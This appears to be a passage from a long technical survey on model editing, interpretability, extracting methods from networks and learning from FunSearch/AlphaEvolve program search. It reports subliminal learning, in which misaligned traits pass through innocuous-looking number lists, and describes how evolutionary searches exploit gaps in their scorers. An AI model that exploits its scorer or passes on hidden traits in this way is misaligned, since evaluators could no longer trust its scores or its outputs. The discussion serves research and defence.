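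Meng and colleagues also ran ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name, and they carried over best to reworded prompts when made around layer 18, within the range the researchers had identified by tracing. They took this as evidence that they understood where the model stores facts.

The comparison used averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues tested whether its result also held for individual facts, using 652 that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already knew. Tracing located many of these outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually make their edits. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit at layer 6 should change a fact located at layer 6 more easily than one located at layer 18.

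They measured the success of an edit by

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. At layer 6, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most layers, the correlation was close to zero. Knowing only which layer they had edited explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

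Those figures overstate the case a little. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when they forced the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, the task most like tracing itself. I think the result is sound for short factual prompts in models of this size.

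Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do. Every layer adds to the same running activations, so a strong enough change at one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact. The two groups cite conflicting evidence on how interchangeable layers are. Meng and colleagues cite a finding that reordering layers changes a model's behaviour very little, while Hase and colleagues cite one that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

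*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to several matrices in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. The paper starts by observing that any linear transformation can serve as a memory of keys and values. This is why ROME can work on such different models, but it also makes writing a new fact into a matrix weak evidence that the old fact was stored there.

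Causal tracing therefore finds where activations carry information about an answer during a run, while editing finds where changing the weights can override that answer. A researcher who claims that facts are stored at layer 6 should make the same edit at other layers and show, for each fact, that it works less well there. People who only want to change an answer can skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, used the default layer in an editing toolkit.

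### Whether an edit changes knowledge or only an answer

Someone who learns that a friend has a new brother can also work out that the brother has a new sibling. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests whether edited models make such connections. It uses six kinds of question, illustrated here by an edit that gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

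| What the question tests | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Carminowe has Prince as a sibling |
| Facts about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Other names for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
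| Other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | Prince's mother is unchanged |

The evaluation included only edits that had worked on the original question, and only test questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, average accuracy after weight edits was between 38% and 66%. Accuracy was at least 86.8% in every setting when questions used another name for the subject. But for ROME on GPT-2, it was 26.5% on logical consequences and about 38% on both kinds of two-step question.

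ROME also scored only 37.6% on unrelated facts about the same subject. The model had answered these questions correctly before the edit, so it got well over half of them wrong afterward. CounterFact's test of similar subjects cannot detect this damage because it covers only other subjects and has no questions about Prince's mother.

Later papers differ on which questions are hardest. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical consequences the most challenging category, whereas *RIPPLECOT* (2024) points to multi-step questions, where accuracy falls as the number of steps grows. Cohen and colleagues' GPT-2 results suggest that the hardest type depends on the editing method. ROME and MEMIT did worst on logical consequences, but MEND, which trains a separate network to make the edits, did worst on two-step questions.

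These failures might only show that the models reason badly. To check, Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in a prompt starting with "Imagine that" instead of editing the weights. This beat ROME by more than 10 points on average for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and by 29 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The models could evidently draw more of the inferences when the fact was in the prompt, so part of the problem lies in how ROME stores it. The limitation resembles that of the invented biographies, where a model could reproduce a fact but not answer questions about it. Meng and colleagues say that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing what a model says about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark.

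Among 200 wrong answers from LLaMA after ROME edits, only 20.5% repeated the original answer, while 45% were evasions such as "unknown" and 34.5% were wrong names or unrelated text. A researcher who checks only whether the answer changed could easily mistake this disruption for a successful intervention.

### Ordinary use and repeated edits

Even the first answer is less reliable than early tests suggested. Yang, Sun and colleagues (*The Mirage of Model Editing*, 2025) tried to correct Llama-2-7b-chat's wrong answers with six editing methods. Under ordinary question-answering conditions, the edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier studies.

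The researchers traced the gap to four features of the earlier tests. The tests reused the exact prompt from the edit. They also used *teacher forcing*, which means supplying the correct earlier tokens while the model predicts the next one, so one mistake could not cause others. Finally, they cut the output to the length of the right answer and gave credit for partly correct answers. The table shows ROME's results on Llama-3-8B, using 3,000 questions, as the researchers removed these features. Each row keeps the changes above it.

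| Change to the test | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Earlier style of test | 98.5 |
| Add ordinary task instructions to the prompt | 93.0 |
| Continue from the model's own tokens | 85.1 |
| Have another language model judge the whole answer | 78.3 |
| Let the output run until the model ends it | 55.6 |

The largest drop comes from letting the model finish its answer. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another gave the right date for April Fools' Day and then contradicted it. These models did produce the new answer, so part of the 55.6% figure reflects damage to their writing. A test of an edit should record whether the new answer appears and whether the text after it makes sense.

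Damage builds up when researchers edit the same model repeatedly. After 1,000 single edits, ROME and MEMIT corrected at most 0.2% of the questions on any of the three models tested. A simple form of fine-tuning corrected 40.5% on average, while the other five methods averaged about 3%. Accuracy on unrelated questions averaged 21.3% across all six methods. MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 changes in one batch, but no method reached 30% in the batch experiments. When Yang and colleagues applied 100 edits in five batches of 20, each new batch was less effective and disrupted the earlier ones.

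These methods date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones designed to limit side effects may do better. When testing where knowledge lies, it is best to start every edit from a fresh copy of the original weights, so that damage from earlier edits doesn't accumulate and distort later results.

Researchers have often recovered knowledge that an edit had removed or overwritten. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) examines this problem.

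### Interventions on materials science

The experiments above concern isolated facts. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, which matters more for expertise. Researchers have also begun to intervene on scientific concepts. *Physics Steering* (Fear, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) reports causal control over concepts in a large model trained on physics.

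*Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model* (Buehler, July 2026) shows more clearly what interventions add to decoding. Buehler examined a small version of Google's Gemma 4. He first used the Jacobian lens and a more direct readout to turn the model's activations for 50 descriptions of materials into lists of words. With the target terms left out, these lists were enough to identify 9 of 10 families of mechanism in a blind test.

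In a separate set of 72 prompts, those about the same physical mechanism produced similar activations. An audit found that the numerical comparisons in the prompts explained this pattern as well as the physics did. For example, two questions might have similar activations because both involve a quantity going from 10 to 20, regardless of the physics. The pattern alone therefore doesn't show that the model's activations are organised by physics.

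Buehler then compared pairs of prompts that differed only in the direction of the physical input. For example, both prompts might give the rule that a metal gets stronger as its grains get smaller, but one makes the grains smaller and the other makes them larger. If the model applies the rule, the difference between the two sets of activations should point towards "stronger" or "weaker" accordingly. Of the 60 laws tested, 40 had a direction, and the difference pointed the correct way for 39 of those 40. Controls based only on wording were near chance.

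That result is still a form of decoding. To test whether the model uses what was decoded, Buehler changed the activations in both directions and watched the probabilities of the model's answers. In all 12 matched cases, the probabilities moved in the intended direction, either towards the physically correct answer or away from it. If each case had been a coin toss, this would happen about once in 4,000 attempts. The count ignores the size of the shift, so a change from 60% to 62% would count as much as one from 60% to 95%.

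Another result of the interventions complicates the claim about physics. Activations patched from one problem could change the answer to a problem about a different mechanism, even in a different answer format. The patch must have carried something general, perhaps just "the quantity goes up" or "the quantity goes down". A model needs such a signal to apply a law, but the signal doesn't contain the law. The comparison of paired prompts also doesn't settle whether the model has learned the law, because it measured whether the model followed a law that the test supplied. A useful further test would leave the law out, so that the model had to rely on what it learned in training about how the materials behave.

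Buehler's interventions are good evidence that the model used the activations he changed. ROME provides similar evidence that the outputs of the middle MLPs affect a model's answers, but it doesn't establish which weights held the original fact. Both support claims at the *used* level, but neither procedure produces anything *portable*. The value v\* that makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris is a list of numbers that only that model's later layers can use, and a researcher has to choose "Paris" before she can calculate it. An engineer with Buehler's patches could change Gemma's answer about one metal, but she would still need Gemma to get an answer about another.

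## Turning part of a network into a standalone method

Researchers who want a method that runs without the original network can work out the network's algorithm and write it down, fit a formula to one part of the network, or copy some of its weights and build a small tool around them. They can also train a second network to imitate the first, which transfers the skill without explaining how it works.

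| Method | When it fits | What comes out | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer the algorithm | The network is small and the task has known mathematics | A procedure anyone can program | Another network may do the task differently |
| Fit a formula to one part | The part has few inputs and outputs, and they mean something | An equation | The researchers' assumptions may have supplied most of it |
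| Export weights | Part of a large model looks useful but nobody can state its rule | A file of numbers and a small trained layer | The trained layer may be doing the work |
| Train an imitator | Only performance matters | Another network | Nobody understands either network |

### Reverse-engineering modular addition

The clock-arithmetic network that Sharkey and colleagues mention is the best-known case of researchers writing down a network's algorithm. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the total is 113 or more. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right.

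According to Nanda and colleagues, it does the following, where p is the modulus:

1. Convert a and b to points on a circle, at angles 2πka/p and 2πkb/p. The whole number k is a *frequency*. It sets how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle.
2. Combine the two points to get the cosine and sine of the total angle, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
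3. Score every possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.
4. Repeat this for a few other frequencies, add up the scores and choose the c with the highest total.

With a modulus of 5, the answer to 3 + 4 is 2. The algorithm gives these scores:

| c | a + b − c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
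|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **5** | **1** | **1** | **2** |
| 3 | 4 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone would pick the right answer, but by a margin of only 0.69. Adding frequency 2 widens the margin to 2.5, because the wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at the other. Extra frequencies matter much more with a modulus of 113, where a single frequency puts the right answer only 0.0015 ahead of the nearest wrong one. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

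Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies by taking a Fourier transform of the network's weights, which splits a list of numbers into waves. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, made up almost all of the matrix that turns the MLP's activations into scores, and the remainder was under 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along each of those directions, the cosine or sine of the total angle explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the activations.

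They then altered the network, whose loss (the error that training reduces) was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Removing the ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing at random (4.73). Keeping only those directions halved it. Finally, they replaced the network's scores with a sum of five cosine terms, one per frequency, each multiplied by a fitted constant. The loss fell to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the standalone formula did slightly better than the original network.

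This case is useful because the right answers are known, so researchers can check the extraction thoroughly. The formula itself has no practical use, since one line of code adds numbers modulo 113.

It also shows that a network can contain a method worth extracting before its test scores improve. The network spent its first 1,400 passes through the data memorising the training pairs. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually came to rely on the five frequencies, but it still did poorly on new pairs. Performance on new pairs improved only when weight decay, a pressure towards small weights, removed the memorised answers.

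Nanda and colleagues' original account described what enters and leaves the MLP, but not how the MLP turns one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked this out for a closely related kind of network in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. Each neuron computes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and adding up their outputs approximates the area under the whole curve, which equals the cosine the network needs. They used this account to bound the MLP's error without trying every input, and confirmed their results on another 150 networks.

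### Different algorithms for the same task

An account of one network may not hold for the next. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. They call the algorithm above the *Clock*. When they fixed a network's attention so that it always weighted both numbers equally, they found a different algorithm, which they call the *Pizza*. It averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and works out the answer from the direction of that point. The score for c becomes

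|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The first factor depends on how far apart a and b are. With a modulus of 5 and both frequencies, the Clock gives the right answer a total of 2 for both 1 + 1 and 3 + 4. The Pizza gives it 2 for 1 + 1 but only 1.12 for 3 + 4. If two numbers lie opposite each other, their average falls at the centre and has no direction. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both average to the centre, although their answers are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles. A Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

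Researchers can tell the Clock and Pizza algorithms apart by checking whether the score of the right answer varies with a − b. On one circle of the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99.2% of the variance in the scores, compared with 75.4% for the Clock. The algorithm a network learned depended on its width and on how much of its attention Zhong and colleagues left free to vary. Only 34.3% of their one-layer networks met their test for arranging the numbers in circles, so neither formula describes most of them.

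Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined each group as a whole. In a Pizza network and a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, more than 99% of the variance within a group lay in two dimensions. Both networks showed the filled disc that the Pizza predicts rather than the bare circle that the Clock predicts. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, they concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. Members of the same research group had already proposed, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), that a single general algorithm covers both MLPs and transformers.

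The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Zhong and colleagues relied mostly on the outputs, where one example network's scores depended on a − b far more than the other's. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at the shape of the activations, but two networks could share a shape and still differ in how strongly their scores depend on a − b. The cosine formula is a valid way to add numbers regardless, but researchers still disagree about whether a given network uses it, even for a one-layer network on a well-understood task.

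Researchers can also miss an algorithm by looking for it in the wrong terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency at once, and so looked much harder to interpret, because the Fourier transform used to study them was suited to addition. Modulo 7, each number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴. Multiplying them adds the exponents and gives 3⁶, which is 1, and this matches 2 × 4 = 8, which is also 1 modulo 7. A transform based on the exponents picks out a few clear frequencies and shows that these networks, too, work by adding, in this case adding exponents.

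### Fitting a formula to one part of a network

Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a lot of manual effort, even for a tiny network. *Symbolic regression* automates some of this work. A program assembles formulas from operations such as +, × and log, keeps the short, accurate ones, and recombines them into new candidates. The search is difficult because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables.

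In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) train a network first and then fit formulas to its parts separately, to shrink the search for formulas. Suppose an answer depends on two unknown functions, one inside the other, and each has a billion candidate formulas. Searching for both together means considering 10¹⁸ combinations. If a network has already learned each function in a separate part, two searches of a billion formulas each are enough.

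They used *graph networks*, which suit systems of interacting objects. One part of the network produces a list of numbers, called a message, for every pair of particles. The program adds up the messages arriving at each particle, and a second part of the network turns the sum into an acceleration. The messages could therefore represent forces, but they don't have to, because the first part can scramble the forces and the second part can undo the scrambling.

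Whether the messages matched the true forces depended on how tightly the messages were constrained. With 100 numbers per message and no penalty, they had almost no linear relationship to the forces (r² of 0.036 at most). When Cranmer and colleagues allowed only as many numbers as there were dimensions of space, r² was at least 0.947 in every simulation shown. A penalty on large messages worked about as well for springs and orbits, but for electric charges it gave an r² of 0.004 or less. It makes sense to try more than one constraint before concluding that a network has no readable rule.

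The method recovered known force laws from simulations. On a detailed dark matter simulation, it also produced a formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter from nearby structures. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes this formula as new. The formula was more accurate than the network on data unlike the training data, which is a good reason to prefer a formula even when nobody needs to read it. It describes simulated dark matter, so astronomers would still have to test it against observations.

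Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the approach to the solar system. They took the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained a graph network on the first 30 years of data and used the last three to check it. They then gave a symbolic regression program 500 examples of the forces the network had learned.

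The program scores each formula by dividing the reduction in error by the added complexity, both measured against the next simpler formula. In an invented example, A/r has an error of 0.30 and a complexity of 3, while A/r² has an error of 0.02 and a complexity of 5, so A/r² scores 0.28/2 = 0.14. A third formula, with an extra term, has an error of 0.019 and a complexity of 9, so it scores only 0.001/4 = 0.00025. The program would choose A/r².

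It chose Newton's law of gravitation. The researchers then used the law to re-estimate the masses of the bodies, which they had not supplied, and the estimates matched the known values almost perfectly. The formula also predicted the orbits far more accurately than the network did.

The researchers had built in a great deal of physics beforehand:

- Forces act between pairs of bodies, and the forces on each body add up.
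- The force of A on B is equal and opposite to the force of B on A (Newton's third law).
- Each body has one fixed number, and its acceleration is the total force divided by that number (Newton's second law).
- The laws are the same everywhere and in every direction. The network saw only the displacements between bodies, and the researchers rotated the whole system at random during training.
- Simple formulas are better than complicated ones.

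That left the program to find how force depends on distance and on the two masses. This is a real result, but a much smaller one than discovering mechanics from a list of positions. The data, which Lemos and colleagues call observations, also came from NASA's tables of computed positions. Those tables rest on a gravitational model fitted to observations, so the numbers the network learned from already depended on the law.

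The built-in structure probably explains much of the success. The orbit models that Posner and colleagues cite predicted planetary motion accurately without learning Newton's laws, whereas this network had places reserved for forces and masses. Symbolic regression therefore works best where scientists already know the general form of an answer and lack one piece of it. It has the advantage of first fitting a formula to the network's own outputs, so the formula describes what the network learned. Goodfire instead fitted its simple Alzheimer's classifier to people's diagnoses.

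### Exporting weights from a cell model

Biologists often can't say in advance what form an answer will take, but they can still copy useful weights out of a model without knowing the rule those weights follow. Kendiukhov (2026) did this in *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, using scGPT, a transformer trained on single-cell measurements of gene activity. He wanted a tool that would arrange blood cells by how far they had developed from stem cells into T cells, monocytes and other mature types.

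A pair of AI agents, one running analyses and one reviewing them, first screened dozens of hypotheses about scGPT against fixed thresholds. Blood development was the first to pass, and Kendiukhov took over from there. His extraction has four steps:

1. Describe a cell by the activity x of 1,200 genes.
2. Take a 1,200 × 1,200 matrix from each of scGPT's 96 attention heads and average them within the early, middle and late layers. Then calculate xA_early − xA_mid and xA_mid − xA_late, which gives 2,400 numbers. This step involves no training.
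3. Train an *adaptor*, a linear map from those 2,400 numbers to 10. The target is that the angle between two cells should reflect how many developmental steps separate their types in a curated tree of blood-cell stages.
4. Train a small classifier on the 10 numbers for each task.

He compared the result with standard tools on cells not used to train the adaptor. The table shows the best of his three adaptors for ordering cells. Branches are the main families of blood cell, and stages are finer steps within them. The AUROC rows show how well each method separates two similar cell types. The last row shows the correlation between each method's ordering and the known stages, ignoring whether the order runs forwards or backwards.

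| Test | Extracted method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Branch, balanced accuracy | **0.828** | 0.826 (raw gene activity) |
| Branch, macro-F1 | 0.584 | **0.621** (Palantir) |
| Stage, balanced accuracy | 0.552 | **0.567** (raw gene activity) |
| Stage, macro-F1 | 0.216 | **0.242** (Palantir) |
| CD4 or CD8 T cell, AUROC | **0.867** | 0.849 (scVI) |
| Monocyte or macrophage, AUROC | **0.951** | 0.947 (Scanpy-DPT) |
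| Developmental order | **0.439** | 0.331 (Palantir) |

The extracted method has mixed results at identifying cells, and two of its improvements are tiny. It was also no better than raw gene activity when a standard program had to find the branches without labels. Its clearest advantage is in ordering cells by development.

That advantage is hard to interpret because Kendiukhov trained the adaptor on distances in a tree of blood-cell stages, then scored every method on new cells by how well its ordering matched the stages in the same tree. Palantir and the other trajectory tools were not trained on those distances. Some of the lead may therefore come from the tree, which human experts had already written down, and not from scGPT.

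The reported significance is also probably too high. The paired tests give an average gap of 0.293 between the extracted method and Palantir, although their scores of 0.439 and 0.331 differ by only 0.108. The tests seem to have used signed correlations, which penalise a tool for reversing the order even though the direction is arbitrary. The 88 test splits also drew on only 15 donors, a limitation Kendiukhov acknowledges.

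He then tried to shrink the tool. Three 1,200 × 1,200 matrices, stored at four bytes per number, take up 17.3 of the original 17.5 MB. Each is an average over many heads, though Kendiukhov describes them as three pooled heads. Replacing them with the matrix from a single head, the fifth in layer 2, cut the file to 5.9 MB with no significant loss on any of eight measures. Approximating that matrix with 64 simple factors cut the file to 0.73 MB, but the result was significantly worse on five of the eight measures.

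Each factor takes one weighted combination of genes as input and outputs another. Kendiukhov removed the factors one at a time and added up the losses in accuracy. Four factors accounted for 66.2% of the total. They corresponded to recognisable groups of genes, such as one that separates B cells from T cells and natural killer cells. But keeping only those four reduced accuracy on branches from 0.820 to 0.572, so the 66.2% doesn't measure how well they work alone.

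The published equations imply that the finished tool could be much smaller still. Multiplying by scGPT's matrices is a linear operation, and so is the adaptor. If F is the combined matrix from step 2, and W and b are the adaptor's weights and offset, the ten numbers are

z = W(xF − b)

Multiplying F and W in advance gives one table of 1,200 × 10 weights, plus ten constants. This takes about 48 kB and gives exactly the same output as the 17.5 MB version. The file sizes above therefore measure how much of scGPT someone needs to keep to train an adaptor, and overstate what they need to run one.

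An adaptor trained directly on the 1,200 genes could represent the same table, so scGPT's matrices can only have helped by making training more likely to find a good one. Someone could measure that help by training the same adaptor on the same tree twice more, once on raw gene activity and once with random matrices in place of scGPT's, but the main benchmark includes neither comparison.

In one of Kendiukhov's comparisons, a neural network trained directly on raw gene activity was better than the standalone method at identifying stages (0.504 against 0.468) but worse at separating CD4 from CD8 T cells (0.827 against 0.856) and monocytes from macrophages (0.920 against 0.956). This network was trained on each task separately and without the distances in the tree, so its lower scores could be due to the lack of either scGPT or the tree.

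The practical case for the tool is stronger. A full round of tests took about 3.4 minutes, compared with 118 minutes for the usual approach of running every cell through scGPT and training a classifier on the output. The extracted method also significantly outperformed that approach on six of eight measures. It transferred to two outside collections of cells but failed on a small set from the lung.

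Kendiukhov is the only author, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. He repeated the extraction on a different subject, communication between cells, where it beat a simple two-component PCA by 0.006. He says the blood-cell tool is, to his knowledge, the first competitive and biologically useful algorithm extracted from such a model through interpretability. The weights work outside scGPT, so the claim of portability holds, but it is much less certain that they contain knowledge the gene measurements and the developmental tree couldn't have supplied.

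### Copying skill without explaining it

If performance is all that matters, there are easier ways to transfer it, such as *distillation*, in which a student network learns to match a teacher network's output probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives a photograph of a wolf a probability of 0.70 for "wolf", 0.29 for "husky" and 0.01 for "teapot". The student can learn from these probabilities that this wolf looks like a husky, which it couldn't learn from the label "wolf" alone. The student can be much smaller than the teacher and still perform well. Researchers also used a student network to check that chess concepts from AlphaZero were teachable before showing them to people.

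A *task vector* moves a skill by arithmetic on the weights. If θ₀ is a model's list of weights before extra training on some task and θ₁ is the list afterwards, the task vector is

τ = θ₁ − θ₀

Adding τ, or a fraction of it, to another model that started from θ₀ often gives that model some of the skill, and subtracting it can weaken the skill. Neither requires knowing what any number in τ does. The two models normally need the same starting weights, because weights in the same position in separately trained networks have no particular relation to each other.

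In 2025, Alex Cloud and his colleagues described a stranger case, which they called *subliminal learning*. They gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before. The effect generally disappeared when they trained a different model on the numbers. They also passed on misaligned behaviour in this way, so the method can transfer faults as well as skills.

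They proved a result that helps explain why the starting point matters. In simplified form, suppose that the teacher and student both start from θ₀ and that the teacher's weights have since changed by a small amount Δ. The matrix J describes how the outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in the weights, so the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. One training step of size η, aimed at reducing the squared difference, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. To find out whether the student is moving in the teacher's direction, take the product of the two changes:

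Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

This can't be negative, so the step never moves the student opposite to Δ, whatever the inputs. The lists of numbers have nothing to do with owls, but the change that produced the teacher's preference also slightly altered how it writes numbers, so a student that imitates the numbers can acquire the preference too. A student that started from other weights would have a different J, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The guarantee also covers only small changes and doesn't determine which parts of Δ the student will pick up.

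These methods show that expertise can be transferred while remaining tacit. A distilled student model can pass the tests for both portable and transferred knowledge even though nobody involved can state what it learned. Knowledge of how to build a TEA laser spread between laboratories in a similar way, more through contact than through written instructions.

The owl experiment goes further than the laser in that a person could study every list of numbers without learning anything about owls. Material that teaches a machine may therefore be useless to a human reader. If a researcher extracts an explanation from a model and tests it by training a student on text that the same model wrote, any improvement may have come from the explanation or from something the text never stated. Training a student based on an unrelated model, using the same explanation reworded by a person, would help to distinguish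 these causes.

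## Learning from programs and proofs found by automated search

An automated search that writes programs produces results people can read and run without decoding activations or exporting weights. Understanding those results can still take days, because a search may produce thousands of programs, much of the code in the best one may do nothing, and there is no human programmer to ask about the idea behind it.

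### How the search works

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, an evolutionary program search from Google DeepMind. Their main test was the *cap set* problem. A cap set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three different vectors add up to zero modulo 3. In two dimensions, the largest cap sets have four vectors, such as (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to six dimensions. FunSearch attacks the problem in a loop:

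1. A person writes a scorer and a *skeleton*, the part of the program that never changes. Here the skeleton goes through all the vectors in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't break the rule. The score is the size of the finished set.
2. FunSearch picks two stored versions of the function that assigns priorities, favouring versions that are short and score well. It puts them in a prompt, followed by the first line of an empty third version.
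3. A language model fills in the third version.
4. The scorer runs it. FunSearch throws it away if it crashes, takes too long or produces something invalid, and otherwise stores it with its score on every input.
5. The loop repeats, about a million times for the published results.

FunSearch puts programs with identical scores into one group and picks group i with probability

Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σ exp(sⱼ/T)

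where sᵢ is the group's overall score and T controls how strongly the search favours high scores. If T = 1, it picks a group that scores 12 about 7.4 times as often as a group that scores 10. To avoid getting stuck on one idea, FunSearch also divides the programs among separate "islands". Every four hours, it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one from a top program on a surviving island.

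The database is therefore an incomplete history of the search, because it lacks the failed programs and everything on the emptied islands. Anyone who wants to study a search afterwards should keep a separate log of every program, with its score and parents.

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of language model samples, while FunSearch needs millions. AlphaEvolve's prompts can also include background and expert advice. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that displays AlphaEvolve's programs as a family tree.

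### Why a program can teach more than its output

One of FunSearch's results is a collection of 237,984 vectors, generated by a program only a few lines long. A reader can learn more from the program than from the list of vectors, because the code shows which coordinates it treats alike. The reader can also change a line to find out whether it matters, and run the program at another size.

Programs for practical tasks can contain rules that fit in a sentence. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch on *online bin packing*, the task of putting items into as few bins as possible without knowing what comes next. The usual "best fit" rule puts each item in the fullest bin that has room. Several of the programs it evolved did this only when the item would fill the bin almost completely, and otherwise usually chose a bin with more space.

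Suppose one bin has 5 units free, another has 9, and the next item takes 4. Best fit uses the first bin and leaves a gap of 1 that may never be filled. The rule evolved by FunSearch uses the second and leaves 5 units free in both. On the benchmark with the most items, best fit used 4.94% more bins than a theoretical minimum. FunSearch's rule, which had evolved on much smaller problems, used 2.47% more than that minimum.

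Romera-Paredes and colleagues think FunSearch works well partly because it favours objects that a short program can describe. Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, counters that about 40 lines of code could find the largest cap set by trying every possibility, given enough time. Shortness alone therefore can't explain the success. The scorer's time limit excludes his program, so FunSearch favours programs that are both short and fast.

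Some evolved programs teach very little. Georgiev and colleagues mostly ran AlphaEvolve in *search mode*, where each program is a search method with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. The final object may come from a chain of these programs. The programs are hard to interpret, so mathematicians study the object instead. In *generalizer mode*, a program has to construct a good object for any size n. This is harder, but the program is more likely to contain a general idea.

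### How to read an evolved program

1. Check the score. Save the program's output as plain data and test it with a new checker, written from the mathematical definition.
2. Look for exploitation of the scorer. Ask whether a worthless object could get a high score.
3. Trace the lineage. Follow the program's ancestors back and read the changes that raised the score.
4. Delete code. Remove one part at a time, rerun the program, and leave the part out if the output stays the same.
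5. Test other sizes, including some outside the range used in the search.
6. State the idea in words or a formula. Write a new program from that statement alone and compare its output with the original's.
7. Prove the statement, or try to construct a counterexample.

The first two steps come before the others because a search will exploit any gap between what the scorer measures and what its designer wanted. For example, a scorer for two-dimensional cap sets might count the entries in a list and check every group of three different vectors. A list that repeats (0, 0) a hundred times has no such group to check, so it scores 100, although the largest cap set in two dimensions has only four vectors.

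Real exploits can be more elaborate. One mathematician told Bäuerle and colleagues that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined what its length meant. Saving the output as plain data would prevent this. Georgiev and colleagues describe a different weakness, in which a condition should hold everywhere, such as a function being positive, but the scorer checks it only at separate points. A program can then find a function that dips below zero between them. A second checker that uses the same points would repeat the mistake, so it needs a different method, preferably an exact one.

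Tracing the lineage saves reading because most programs in a record change nothing important. Davis obtained figures for FunSearch's best run on a problem related to cap sets. The starting program scored 1,161 points below the optimum. After 840 calls to the language model, the gap was 468, and after 88,548 calls it was 75. The run reached the optimum after 1,732,100 calls. About 60% of the improvement came in the first 0.05% of the calls, though the last few points may depend on the most interesting idea.

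Readers can't rely on the language model to explain its changes. Davis points out that FunSearch never gives the model a description of the problem it is working on. A routine's name also doesn't show that the routine matters, so the procedure includes deleting code and rerunning the program to check.

### A symmetry in the cap set code

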